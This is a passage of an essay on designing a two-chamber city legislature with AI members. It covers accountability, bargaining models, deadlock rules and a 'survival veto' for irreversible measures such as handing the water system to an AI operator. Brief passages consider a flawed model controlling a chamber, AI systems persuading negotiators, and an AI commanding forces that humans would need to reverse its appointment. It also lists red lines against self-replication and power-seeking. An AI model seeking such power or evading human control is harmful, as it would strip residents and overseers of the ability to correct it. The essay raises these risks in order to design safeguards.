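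Asking the losers may be a better test of acceptance. Elections work partly because people who lose accept the result and wait for the next one. I know of no experiment that asked people whether they would comply after an AI member's vote made them lose something they cared about. Even if they did comply, this would show only that they put up with the system, not whether an AI should have power over them.

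### Who answers for an AI member's vote?

Suppose the handover passes by one vote, the operator fails, and residents go without clean water for a month. Residents can vote out the human members who supported the handover, and a court can imprison any who took bribes. An AI member has no career to lose and can't meaningfully be imprisoned. If it has no interests, punishing it is pointless, and the threat of punishment won't make it more careful.

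James Madison argued in *The Federalist* No. 57 (1788) that representatives are kept from oppressing people partly because their laws also apply to themselves and their friends. The city's AI members lack this restraint when they vote on drinking water, because they don't drink it.

One reply is that humans can answer for the AI, as government bodies in the UAE do for their AI agents. This works reasonably well when an agent carries out a task for one department, but less well for a member who is meant to judge independently. If the appointing commission controls the AI's votes closely enough to deserve the blame, the commission effectively holds the seat. If it doesn't, residents would be punishing people for a decision they didn't make. The commission could still be responsible for choosing a bad system or for keeping it after warnings, which is roughly how voters judge a politician who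 appoints a bad official.

Another reply is that accountability is meant to prevent repeated mistakes as well as to punish. Removing a politician does both, and a city can also prevent an AI from repeating a mistake. It could suspend every copy of a faulty model on the same day. It could also give the model the water decision again with different facts and see whether its vote changes, which nobody can reliably do with a human who remembers the first vote. But removal helps only if the replacement is better, and it does nothing for residents if the harm is irreversible. It also requires people to recognise bad performance, which Rost fears they could no longer do with a far more capable system.

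Defenders of AI members can also point out that many human officials are hard to remove. Italy's senators for life and most members of Britain's House of Lords never face voters, which weakens the claim that every lawmaker must be electable. But these lawmakers can still be jailed for corruption or publicly disgraced, and they live under the laws they pass. Britain also decided that its unelected chamber should usually only delay legislation, so the comparison supports giving AI members a suspensive veto more than it supports giving them an equal vote.

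I think the objection succeeds against AI members whose votes can decide a measure without humans being clearly responsible for the result. It is weaker if a human-only chamber must approve everything that passes, because voters then know whom to blame for a bad law, though they may still not know whom to blame when AI members block a good one. Limiting AI to an advisory role doesn't remove the problem either, since a politician can always claim that she only followed the AI's advice, but voters can at least vote her out for it.

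### The four pairings compared

The table applies this evidence to the four pairings under concurrent passage. No study has tested any pairing as a whole, so the entries are inferences from smaller experiments, except where evidence is marked as missing.

| Pairing | Accuracy | Accountability | Speed | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human-only chambers with AI advisers | Probably better than humans alone, but members may follow bad advice | Voters can remove everyone who votes, if the members are elected | Drafting is faster; no evidence that laws pass sooner | AI systems can persuade both chambers but have no votes; no tests on legislators |
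| One human-only chamber and one mixed | May improve on factual questions; no direct evidence | Clear for measures that pass; unclear for measures that AI votes block | No evidence | AI systems have votes as well as persuasion, but the human-only chamber is a check |
| One human-only chamber and one all-AI | The AI chamber may catch human errors, but its members may share their own; no direct evidence | Clear for measures that pass; very weak when the AI chamber refuses | The AI chamber could vote within minutes, but its refusal stops a measure; no evidence on the total time | A hidden flaw in one widely used model could control a chamber; no evidence |
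| Two mixed chambers | May improve on factual questions, but the same AI errors can reach both chambers; no direct evidence | Weak if AI votes decide the result in both | No evidence | Neither chamber is free of AI votes; no evidence |

The speed column has the least evidence. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes, but writing seldom delays a controversial law. Members need time to bargain and consult their voters, and an AI that produced 50 amendments overnight could easily slow them down.

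On present evidence, two human-only chambers with AI advisers seem the safest choice. They can get much of the benefit of AI analysis, and voters keep the power to remove the people who decide. The main argument for adding AI votes is that members may ignore good advice, as people did with the hotel reviews. The radiologists, by contrast, followed bad advice, and they might have done better if the AI had voted separately after they had made up their own minds.

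The city could test this without changing its charter. For two or three years, AI systems could cast unofficial votes and record forecasts on every measure, and officials would keep these sealed until the humans had voted. The city could then check whose forecasts were more accurate and how often AI votes would have changed the result. The trial would not measure persuasion, because the AI systems would be silent, and it would be too short to settle a question like the water handover. But it would give the city some evidence about its own decisions before any AI had a binding vote.

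## What does requiring both chambers to agree achieve, and what does it cost?

Under concurrent passage, the city's handover of its water system can pass with 82 votes, if 51 come from the Assembly and 31 from the Review Chamber. It can fail with 130 votes in favour, if all 100 Assembly members support it and the Review Chamber splits 30 to 30. Przeworski, a political scientist, calls bicameralism a "supermajoritarian device" for this reason, and points out that supermajority rules protect the status quo indiscriminately.

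In the city, requiring both chambers to agree makes it hard to replace the human staff while they run the water system. Once the AI operator has its 20-year contract, the same rule makes it hard to remove the operator, because a measure to end the contract early would also need both chambers, and the 30 AI members could block it.

Most of the classic arguments for accepting this drawback work only if the two chambers have different members or different goals.

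### Consent from different interests

In the essays collected as *Union and Liberty*, John C. Calhoun, a US senator and vice-president in the first half of the 19th century, argued that elections alone cannot prevent oppression. They make lawmakers answer to the majority, which can then exploit everyone else. Even if everyone pays the same tax, he argued, the government spends more of the money on some people than on others, so one part of the community gains at another's expense. He proposed that the government act only if every major interest consented through its own majority.

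This argument depends entirely on conflicting interests. Calhoun accepted that if every law affected everyone alike, the right to vote would be protection enough.

A consent rule also protects whoever holds the veto, and they may not be the people who most need protection. Calhoun defended slavery, and enslaved people had no veto. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* (Bottom, Eavey and colleagues, 2000) cites Barry Weingast's argument that equal representation of the states in the US Senate let slave-owning interests block threats to slavery. If the city's AI seats exist to serve its residents, they don't represent a separate interest, and Calhoun's argument gives no reason to grant them a veto. It would give one if the seats represented people whom elections neglect, such as future residents, or if AI systems had interests of their own.

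James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *The Bicameral Legislature*, compared external costs, which a collective decision imposes on people who didn't want it, with decision costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement. A second chamber raises decision costs, so it is worth having only if it reduces external costs by more. Buchanan and Tullock saw "little excuse" for two houses unless they represent people on significantly different bases.

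One example has 39,601 voters in 199 equal constituencies. A bill passes a single house if 100 representatives support it, and each of them needs to please only 100 of 199 constituents. So 10,000 voters, about a quarter of the total, can get what they want if they care strongly and trade favours. Now suppose there is a second house, and each of its constituencies draws voters evenly from all those of the first. The bill's organisers need 10,000 voters for each house. If the two groups overlap at random, about 2,500 voters count towards both, so the bill needs about 17,500 supporters, or 44% of voters. A charter with a single house would have to require a seven-eighths majority to make the bill equally hard to pass.

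The same 10,000 voters could control both houses, but only if they lived in exactly the right places. Each voter would then be very hard to replace and could demand a bigger favour, so Buchanan and Tullock think organisers would settle for a larger coalition. When everyone cares equally about an issue, the second house changes little, because the side with more voters will usually have a majority in both houses.

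The protection comes from having to satisfy different groups of voters, but the city's AI members don't answer to any voters. An AI member may reason differently from a human, but that doesn't mean it represents a different group of people. The charter could assign each AI member a district that cuts across the Assembly's districts, but Buchanan and Tullock's argument would still hardly apply unless the district's residents could remove that member.

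### Bargaining on a scale of 0 to 10

Suppose the city can divide the work instead of handing over everything. The options run on a scale from 0, where human staff run the whole water system, to 10, where the AI operator runs all of it. Every member has a favourite point and prefers options closer to it. The median, the position of the members in the middle, is 4 in the Assembly and 7 in the Review Chamber. An option can replace the status quo only if it is closer than the status quo to both medians.

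If the status quo is 5, nothing can replace it. The Assembly would accept only policies between 3 and 5, and the Review Chamber would accept only policies between 5 and 9, so no alternative is acceptable to both. The same is true of any status quo from 4 to 7, because a move in either direction takes the policy further from one chamber's median.

If the status quo is 2, the Assembly's median member prefers any point between 2 and 6, and the Review Chamber's median member prefers any point above 2. Both would accept any point between 2 and 6, so the result depends on which chamber makes the proposal. If the Assembly can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes 4, its ideal point. If the Review Chamber makes the offer, it proposes a point just below 6, because that is the most the Assembly will accept.

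A chamber can also lose a deal by failing to think ahead. In *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, Nicholas Miller (2017) analyses similar bargaining between a legislature and a president. He distinguishes sincere lawmakers, who pass what they like best, from strategic ones, who anticipate the veto. If the Review Chamber sincerely passed 7, the Assembly would reject it, because 7 is further from 4 than 2 is. The policy would stay at 2, although both chambers would have preferred 4.

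Koenig (2001) reports that George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money distinguish an efficiency dimension of bicameralism from a political one. In this example, moving from 2 to 4 improves efficiency because it makes both chambers better off. Moving from 4 to 6 is political because the Review Chamber gains what the Assembly loses.

An AI adviser could help with both kinds of move. It could search for texts that both chambers prefer to the status quo, much as the Habermas Machine searches for statements that a group will endorse. But an adviser that accurately predicted the Assembly's votes could also tell the Review Chamber how close to 6 it could go. If the charter's drafters want humans to have the advantage, they could let only the Assembly introduce measures and make the last offer, though the Assembly's own AI adviser might still write that offer.

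### Stability

Most real choices involve more than one dimension. The city might argue about who runs the water system as well as the price of water. A single chamber can then keep replacing one policy with another, because some majority usually prefers an alternative to any given policy. In *The core and the uncovered set of bicameral legislatures*, Tsebelis and Money (1997) call the policies that can't be defeated under the decision rule the "core". In a two-chamber legislature, these are the policies that concurrent majorities in both chambers can't replace. In the one-dimensional water example, the core runs from 4 to 7.

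Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, showed that bicameralism tends to create stability, because a coalition with a majority of all the members may lack a majority in one of the chambers and therefore be unable to change policy.

Bottom and colleagues tested this theory on 40 groups of six students. Each student had a favourite point on a two-dimensional map and earned more money the closer the group's decision was to it. Every group had the same six sets of preferences. Ten groups voted as a single chamber, where any four votes could change the policy. The other 30 had two chambers of three students, and a change needed two votes in each. The way the students were divided created a core in 20 of these two-chamber groups but not in the other ten.

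Decisions were more predictable where there was a core. Along the map's horizontal axis, their standard deviation was 13 and 17 points under the two divisions of members that produced a core, 29 in the two-chamber groups without one, and 40 in the single chamber. Differences on the vertical axis were smaller and mostly not significant. One two-chamber group without a core passed six proposals and went through the same cycle of coalitions twice. Having two chambers therefore wasn't enough to make decisions stable, and stability depended heavily on who sat in which chamber.

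Students earned more when the division into chambers made their consent essential. In one group, the two students with almost no power could only appeal to the others' sense of fairness.

The participants were students playing for small sums, and all six deliberated together. This design isolates the effect of the voting rule, but it omits separate debate in each chamber, the part of bicameralism that a shared AI adviser would most affect.

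Tsebelis later generalised the theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone who must agree before a change can be made. Adding one never makes change easier, and it has no effect when the new player's preferences fall within the range the existing players already cover. If the Review Chamber's median were also 4, the theory predicts that it would accept whatever the Assembly most wanted, so the city would be paying for a chamber that prevented nothing.

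### A second opinion

A second chamber may catch mistakes even if it has the same preferences as the first. James Wilson, one of the framers of the US Constitution, thought two chambers could combine information better than one, even if they had the same constituents. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, counts bicameralism among the ways a constitution can make lawmakers get a second opinion instead of acting in haste. Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* contrasts Wilson's view with that of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought a second chamber representing the same people was useless at best.

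In a 1992 article on when two decisions are better than one, Saul Levmore described bicameralism as a "stopping mechanism" against some kinds of government intervention that have only simple-majority support (quoted in Koenig). This mechanism can work even if the two chambers have the same goals, as long as they don't always vote alike.

Suppose each chamber passes 20% of harmful bills and 80% of good ones. If they judge independently, both pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmful bills and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the good ones. Of the bills the first chamber passes, the second stops four-fifths of the harmful ones and a fifth of the good ones.

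Whether a second chamber is worthwhile depends on how many bills are harmful and how much damage they do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bills are harmful and 900 are good. A single chamber would pass 20 harmful bills and 720 good ones, while two independent chambers would pass 4 harmful bills and 576 good ones. The second chamber would stop 16 harmful laws but also block 144 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from the average harmful law is more than nine times the benefit of the average good one. That seems unlikely for routine changes to parking rules, but much more plausible for a measure that could leave the city permanently unable to run its own water system.

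The example probably understates the value of the second chamber because it treats each bill as fixed. In practice, a chamber can amend a flawed bill instead of rejecting it.

### The same AI adviser in both chambers

The two chambers will often make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their decisions is r, and each passes a share p of some type of bill, the share that both pass is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

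With a correlation of 0.5, the chambers together pass 12% of harmful bills and 72% of good ones. The second chamber now stops 8 of every 100 harmful bills that come before the legislature, instead of 16, and the same numbers apply to good bills. With a correlation of 1, the results are the same as for a single chamber. A correlated second chamber stops fewer bills but still takes the city's time and money, though it isn't necessarily worse than having none.

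Two chambers that share an AI adviser could easily reach a correlation of 0.5. This would happen if both followed its advice on a random half of all bills and judged the rest independently, and if the advice were about as reliable as their own judgment.

The formula probably understates the danger, because an adviser's mistakes are unlikely to be spread randomly across bills. If the adviser always underestimates how long the city would need to retrain water operators, both chambers get the same faulty analysis of every bill that depends on that estimate. Their decisions on those bills may be almost perfectly correlated, even if the average correlation across all bills looks low.

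Wilson's argument relied on what Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism* calls the "acoustic separation" of the chambers, which lets each one reach its own view. If both chambers use the same AI adviser, they lose much of that separation, even if their members never meet. Using advisers from different suppliers would restore some of it, but different models share many errors. The Review Chamber could restore more by having its human members record their own assessment of a bill before they see any AI analysis, and by relying on human engineers for the few most important estimates, such as how long retraining would take.

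Each chamber may also check less carefully because the other exists. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes university paperwork that still had glaring errors after several reviews because everyone assumed somebody else had read it. If this reliance raised the share of harmful bills each chamber passes from 20% to 45%, two independent chambers would together pass about 20%, the same as one careful chamber. An AI adviser could make this worse, since members could assume that both the AI and the other chamber had checked the bill.

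### Do second chambers improve laws or only slow them down?

The effect of a second chamber is usually hard to isolate in real legislatures, because countries with two chambers differ from countries with one in many other ways. Bottom and colleagues point out that something else, such as a legalistic culture, could produce both a second chamber and stable policy. Nebraska is the only US state with a single chamber, but its legislature is also officially nonpartisan, so it is hard to separate the effect of having one chamber from the effect of being nonpartisan.

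Steve Erdman, a state senator who wanted Nebraska to return to two houses, said that similar states with two houses had better tax systems, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Proposal would return Nebraska to two-house legislature*. His comparison doesn't show that a second house caused the better tax systems. Erdman also wanted more representation for rural areas. Opponents said that one house was cheaper and easier for the public to follow.

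The most detailed evidence on how chambers treat each other's bills comes from the other states. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, examined 186,453 bills from 2009 to 2018 and analysed 44 states. On average, 73% of the bills that passed one chamber also passed the second.

The second chamber passed a smaller share of bills in states with longer legislative sessions. The pass rate was about 11 percentage points lower when sessions were one standard deviation longer than average than when they were one standard deviation shorter. It was roughly five or six points lower when different parties controlled the two chambers, but the evidence was weaker, and the ideological distance between the chambers had no clear effect. This is surprising because in most classic theories, disagreement between the chambers matters more than the time they have.

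In Utah, where legislative time is short, the two chambers divide the work and mostly accept each other's bills, which Brown and Garlick call "parallel bicameralism". The legislature has about 33 working days in its annual session and passed an average of 462 bills a year over a recent decade. Excluding voting time, the median successful bill got about 4.2 minutes on the floor of the chamber where it started and 2.2 minutes in the other. By sharing the work, a second chamber can help a legislature pass more laws, although the usual justification for having one is nearly the opposite.

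But a lower pass rate doesn't prove that the second chamber improved the law. In 2018, horse racing briefly became illegal in Massachusetts because the state Senate didn't approve a bill that the House had passed. The Senate president was holding the bill back to retaliate against the House Speaker, whose district had the state's largest racing venue, for not acting on one of the Senate's priorities. The data would look the same if the Senate had found a serious flaw in the bill. Brown and Garlick also cite Makse (2022), who found that second chambers in better-resourced legislatures amend more bills, but amendments can make a bill worse as well as better.

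Cases like the Massachusetts one also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. An opponent of the US Constitution who wrote under the name Centinel made this objection in the 1780s. In a passage quoted by Texas Tech University, he argued that under a single chamber, people who feel a grievance "cannot mistake the authors" and can vote them out.

The findings about time suggest that AI advisers could make a second chamber in the city more useful by helping its members study the Assembly's bills. But when Brown and Garlick separated session length from pay and from other spending, which mostly reflects staff, only session length had a clear effect. If AI advice works like extra staff, it may help less than giving human members more days to read and argue. This is only a correlation between states, though, and AI advisers may differ from human staff in important ways.

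### Ways out of deadlock

When the chambers disagree, a charter can let the measure fail or provide a way to settle the dispute. That choice can shift power between human and AI members even if no seats change.

The simplest method is to send the bill back and forth between the chambers, each amending the other's text until they agree or give up. In the city, both chambers keep their absolute veto. But long negotiations favour whoever can wait longest. Bottom and colleagues noted that students who were anxious to leave may have lost bargaining influence. AI members don't get tired and could produce new amendments within minutes, so the charter should probably limit the number of rounds.

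A conference committee is a small group from both chambers that writes a compromise. In the US Congress, most of the negotiators from each house have to support it, and then both houses vote on the text but cannot amend it. This gives the committee a proposer's power. If the status quo is 2 on the water scale, the committee can choose almost any point between 2 and 6 and expect both chambers to accept it. If the Review Chamber sent only AI members, every compromise would need AI support. The charter could prevent this by requiring that most of each chamber's negotiators be human. The committee should also meet in public, because a persuasive AI system would have far fewer people to win over than in a full chamber.

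India has used a joint sitting three times, in 1961, 1978 and 2002. A joint sitting usually favours the larger chamber, but in this city it would also remove the Assembly's veto. The 30 AI members and 30 human members of the Review Chamber could pass a measure with 21 Assembly members, even if the other 79 opposed it.

The city could reduce this risk by letting only humans vote at a joint sitting. Australia instead holds a joint sitting only after dissolving both houses and holding an election, so voters can intervene first. It has held one such sitting, in 1974.

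The charter could also give the Assembly the final word. In France, a bill normally goes back and forth between the houses, then to a joint committee of seven members from each. If that fails, the government can ask the National Assembly to decide. In the city, this rule would give the human-only chamber full control and leave the Review Chamber as little more than an adviser. It would also lose some of the stability of two chambers, since Hammond and Miller found that letting a legislature override an executive veto tends to undermine stability, and a final word for one chamber works in a similar way. Giving the final word to the Review Chamber would be far more dangerous, because 30 AI members and one human could then make law against the wishes of the whole Assembly.

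A time-limited delay makes the Assembly wait before it can have the final word. This gives opponents time to find flaws and persuade the public, and gives the Assembly a reason to compromise if it wants the measure soon. The right length depends on the subject. A year is short compared with a 20-year water contract, but delaying a city's annual budget for a year would effectively block it. In Britain, the House of Lords can therefore delay bills that deal only with money for just a month.

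The table applies each rule to the water scale, with medians of 4 and 7. It assumes that all members vote and bargain strategically.

| Way out | Result from a status quo of 5 | Result from a status quo of 2 | What the 30 AI votes can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttling the bill | Stays at 5 | Between 2 and 6, depending on who makes the last offer | Block any measure |
| Conference committee, then a vote in both chambers | Stays at 5 | Between 2 and 6, as the committee chooses | Block any measure |
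| Joint sitting | The joint median, somewhere from 4 to 7 | The joint median, somewhere from 4 to 7 | Help pass a measure against most of the Assembly |
| Final word for the Assembly | 4 | 4 | Nothing binding |
| Delay, then a final word for the Assembly | 5 during the delay, then 4 | 2 during the delay, then 4, unless they compromise sooner | Delay a measure |

For most measures, a power to delay seems the best fit for a chamber with AI members. The AI members could force the Assembly to reconsider a measure but couldn't block it permanently, and voters would know who made the final decision. The drawback is that the Assembly could also wait out a justified objection. If it approved the handover after a year's delay, the city would still lose its operating skills.

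### Urgent measures

Even Calhoun, who wanted every major interest to have a veto, wrote that governments must be able to command their resources promptly in an emergency. If a city's water became contaminated, residents could not wait for both chambers to pass a bill.

Ireland's constitution lets the lower house shorten the Senate's time to consider a bill if the prime minister certifies that the bill is urgently needed for public peace and security, or because of a public emergency, and the president agrees. The resulting law expires after 90 days unless both houses extend it. In Italy, the government can issue a decree that takes effect immediately but lapses unless both chambers convert it into law within 60 days. Italian governments have used these decrees for much ordinary business, which is a risk with any fast procedure for making law.

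AI members would not necessarily slow the city down, since they could vote within minutes. The humans would need more time, and a very short deadline would make them rely more on AI advice when they had the least time to check it. If the same AI adviser drafted the emergency measure, assessed it and recommended it to both chambers, the second vote would add very little.

The city could therefore limit the fast route to measures that are easy to reverse. The Assembly could be allowed to suspend an AI operator for 30 days by a simple majority, without waiting for the Review Chamber, so the AI members could not block an urgent shutdown. A measure that gave an AI system more control would still need both chambers, however urgent its supporters said it was. Otherwise, a supplier could use a crisis, or even cause one, to get a contract that the city would normally examine for months.

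This rule makes sense only while humans can take over. Late in the contract, the Assembly's emergency power would be almost useless unless the city had paid some people to stay trained for a job the AI operator was already doing.

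## When should one chamber be able to block a measure as irreversible?

If the Review Chamber can only delay measures, the Assembly can wait a year, approve the handover of the water system and let the city's operators retire. A survival veto would be an exception to that limit, allowing the chamber to block measures like this one, where the harm may be both irreversible and catastrophic. No known charter contains exactly this kind of veto, so a designer has to borrow from presidential vetoes, environmental economics and recent proposals about AI.

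### The parts of a survival veto

Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for constitution drafters, shows that designing a veto involves separate choices about which bills it covers, what majority can override it, and when. Singapore's president can veto only a narrow range of bills, including some budgetary ones. In Cyprus, the president has an absolute veto over laws on foreign affairs, defence and security, but legislators can override any other veto by simple majority. In Ecuador, the legislature must wait a year to override the president's veto, and then needs a two-thirds majority.

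A high override threshold can make a veto nearly absolute. US presidents vetoed 173 bills between Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the end of 2012, and Congress, which needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto, overrode only 16.

A survival veto has at least seven parts. The table gives one possible version for the city.

| Part | What the charter must settle | A draft for the city |
|---|---|---|
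| Holder | Who can use the veto | The human members of the Review Chamber; AI members can make them vote on a warning |
| Voting threshold | How many of them must agree | 16 of the 30 |
| Trigger | Which harms count | Only harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible |
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be | Plausible evidence to suspend a measure; clear and convincing evidence of a serious risk to keep it blocked |
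| Duration | How long the block lasts | Six months, unless the reviewer upholds it; then a new review every two years |
| Override | How the Assembly can overcome it | By changing the measure to remove the danger |
| Reviewer | Who decides whether the trigger applies | A court with its own engineers |

Under this draft, the veto starts as a pause and becomes a lasting block only if the evidence holds up.

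### What is waiting worth?

Economists have a precise argument for pausing before an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or log it. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still log it next year, but an owner who logs it cannot undo the decision. If the forest's future value is uncertain, logging has an extra cost because the owner can no longer act on later information.

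Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Let K be the future value of keeping the land as it is and D the future value of developing it, both uncertain today. If the owner will learn the true values before the second period, the value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

where E is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their chances. The first term is what the owner gets on average by learning the values and then picking the better option. The second is what the owner gets by picking now, from the averages alone. The difference is never negative.

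Suppose the water handover would save the city $30 million, but there is a 20% chance that the operator later fails when nobody else can run the system, which would lose the city $100 million. Handing over now is worth $30 million − 0.2 × $100 million = $10 million on average. The city could instead spend a year on tests that reveal whether the danger is real, giving up $5 million in savings. There is an 80% chance that the tests find no danger, in which case the city goes ahead and gains $25 million. Otherwise it cancels the handover and gains nothing. Waiting is worth 0.8 × $25 million = $20 million on average, twice as much as handing over now.

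In the formula, K is 0, and D is 30 with a chance of 80% and −70 with a chance of 20%. The first term is 24 and the second is 10, so keeping the choice open is worth 14 before counting the cost of delay. The city loses savings only in the 80% of cases where it goes ahead, so waiting is better only if delay costs less than 14/0.8 = 17.5. If the city had to pay in every case, for example because the tests were expensive, the limit would be 14.

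Real tests will miss some dangers. If the tests never raise a false alarm but detect a real danger only half the time, waiting is worth 12.5. If they detect it less than a third of the time, acting now is better. If the city learns nothing, waiting is worth only 5, because the city takes the same gamble a year later and has lost a year's savings. Fisher argues more generally that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something.

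A chamber that suspends a measure should therefore have to state what it wants to find out and how. For the water system, it could ask for a drill in which a human crew takes over one treatment plant from the AI operator. The drill would show how well recently trained people cope, but not what happens after 20 years without practice. To estimate that, the city might have to study other places that lost skilled workers and tried to replace them.

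These numbers are also a reason not to make the veto permanent. Refusing the handover for good is worth 0, which is less than approving it immediately. Changing the bill may be better than either. If a reserve crew of trained operators costs 8 over the whole contract and removes the danger, the handover is worth 22, slightly more than waiting for the tests. Some presidents have a line-item veto, which lets them reject part of a bill and sign the rest. With a similar power, the Review Chamber could suspend only the clause that ends the training of new operators.

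A sensible Assembly would choose to wait without a veto, so the city needs one only because the Assembly might act unwisely. Water bills would fall before the next election, but residents would bear the loss many years later, when most of the members who voted for the handover had left office.

### What counts as irreversible?

Almost any law is irreversible in some sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs in one direction, someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working can never get it back. Whether an act is reversible also depends on how narrowly one describes it. A government can demolish a highway it built in May, but it can't change the fact that the highway was there in May. Many losses can be reversed at a price, as when people restore a lost forest, so the useful question is often how much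 reversal would cost.

Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two specific ideas in mind. The first is the loss of flexibility that Arrow and Fisher analysed, which can justify paying extra to keep options open. The second is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people don't value on the same scale as money. Sunstein doesn't mean such things are infinitely valuable, and no policy follows from the second idea alone.

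The water handover mostly fits the first idea. The city values its operators' skills because they keep the water running, and it could estimate what rebuilding those skills would cost. The second idea would fit better if residents permanently lost the power to govern themselves, because few people would think lower bills made up for that loss. A reviewer could reasonably weigh savings against the loss of operating skills but refuse to weigh them against the loss of self-government.

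Permanence alone isn't enough to justify a block on either view. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but people don't take special precautions against it. A trigger therefore has to specify how large the harm must be as well as how long it must last.

### A narrow trigger and a broad one

A broad clause might read:

*The chamber may block any measure that could cause serious or irreversible harm to people, nature or future generations.*

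The wording resembles a San Francisco ordinance, quoted by Sunstein, that refers to "serious or irreversible damage to people or nature". But the ordinance provides only that a lack of full scientific certainty isn't a sufficient reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. It doesn't let anyone block a law. In a veto clause, the word "or" would be too broad, because it would cover serious harms that the city could easily reverse and irreversible harms that hardly matter.

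A narrow clause might read:

*The chamber may suspend a measure that creates a serious risk of (a) at least 1,000 additional deaths, or (b) humans losing control of armed force, or of a service on which lives depend, with no way to regain it within five years.*

The table applies both clauses to three measures. The second measure would go before a national legislature with the same kinds of chamber, because a city has no army.

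| Measure | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| Handing the water system to an AI operator for 20 years | Applies if there is a serious risk that rebuilding a human workforce would take more than five years | Applies |
| Permanently giving an AI system command of the armed forces | Applies | Applies |
| An ordinary spending bill for road repairs | Doesn't apply | Arguably applies, because the city can't get the money or time back |

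For the water bill, the narrow clause replaces a vague argument about irreversibility with a question for engineers, which is how long the city would need to train a competent crew. If the city could do it in three years, the chamber would have no veto, but if it would probably take eight, the chamber could suspend the handover until the Assembly added a reserve crew. The five-year limit is arbitrary, and a city with only a week's supply of stored water might want a much shorter one.

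The military bill shows why the clause has to concern control in practice. The legislature could legally repeal the transfer the next day, but the AI system would by then command the forces that humans might need to enforce the repeal. A 90-day limit wouldn't remove this danger, so a temporary transfer could trigger the clause too. A bill that only let an AI system advise human commanders wouldn't trigger it, unless the commanders could no longer act without the advice.

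The spending bill is the hardest case for the broad clause. If the road repairs used money that could have gone to ambulances, a few people might die as a result, and every death is irreversible. A chamber that could block the bill for this reason could block almost any budget. The threshold of 1,000 deaths prevents this in a city, but it leaves measures that would cause fewer deaths to ordinary politics. In a large country, a routine change to the health budget could affect more than 1,000 lives, so the threshold would have to be higher there.

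An Assembly could avoid the narrow clause by dividing the handover into steps. It could give the AI operator the pumps this year and the treatment plants next year, then stop training staff the year after. Each bill might look reversible by itself, so the reviewer would need the power to consider related measures together, including ones the Assembly has already passed.

### Could AI red lines supply the wording?

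Red lines are limits that AI systems, or the people who use them, should never cross. One influential list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of AI scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or act to unduly increase its power. It also rules out substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, and consistently misleading developers or regulators about any of these dangers.

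These lines concern the behaviour of AI systems, so a charter would have to turn them into tests for legislation. The first is easy to convert because a trigger could cover any measure that "permits an AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval", and a reader could often check a bill against that wording without forecasting anything.

The line on power is much harder to convert. An AI operator that takes over the water system gains power, but it is unclear whether the increase is undue if the Assembly votes for it. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, discusses this problem and suggests wording about actions that give the AI system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This wording is clearer, but it would arguably cover giving the water operator faster computers.

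The post's more useful suggestion is to draw two boundaries, one around what is definitely acceptable and one around what definitely isn't, and then study cases to narrow the grey area between them. For the city, letting an AI system recommend pump settings that human staff then apply would be acceptable, while letting it control every pump with no means for humans to take over would be unacceptable. The grey area would include a system that humans can legally override but haven't practised overriding for years. A charter could list such cases as guidance for the reviewer.

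Some proposed red lines go further than a survival veto. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss unacceptable AI risks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports notable support for forbidding advanced AI from having executive control over critical infrastructure, so that AI systems could recommend actions but never carry them out without a human. Taken literally, this would ban the water handover even for a month with a full human crew standing by. The participants didn't all agree, and they recognised that slow adoption of AI could have large economic and social costs. In discussing weapons, they also worried that a human might approve every step without really checking it, which would comply with a rule like this one without giving the human real control.

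The meeting's proposals on weapons are closer to a usable trigger. They would prohibit any AI system that could launch nuclear weapons autonomously and require explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement. A national charter could presume that a bill violating either rule meets the trigger, so the suspension would begin unless the bill's supporters showed that the danger was absent.

Red lines have the advantage that people wrote them before the dispute, with no particular contract in mind. But a charter should copy the text of the red lines it uses. If it referred to an outside list instead, whoever maintained the list could expand the veto without asking the city. The red lines also deal only with AI, so a separate trigger would have to cover other catastrophes, such as a dam collapse.

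### How much proof, and who checks it?

To use a survival veto, a chamber should have to prove that there is a serious risk of disaster, but not that the disaster is more likely than not. If it had to prove the latter, it could almost never use the veto sensibly. In the water example, refusing the handover for good is better than approving it immediately if the chance of the loss is more than 30/100, or 30%. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 3%. Even a serious risk would be difficult to prove, because experts may be unable to tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk when no city has tried anything similar.

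The required evidence could increase with the length of the block. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) suggests a similar sequence for dangerous AI systems that the law recognises as persons. The authorities would temporarily disable a system that met set indicators of risk, and a board would then examine the case more fully. US law requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. The draft for the city raises its standard of proof in the same way.

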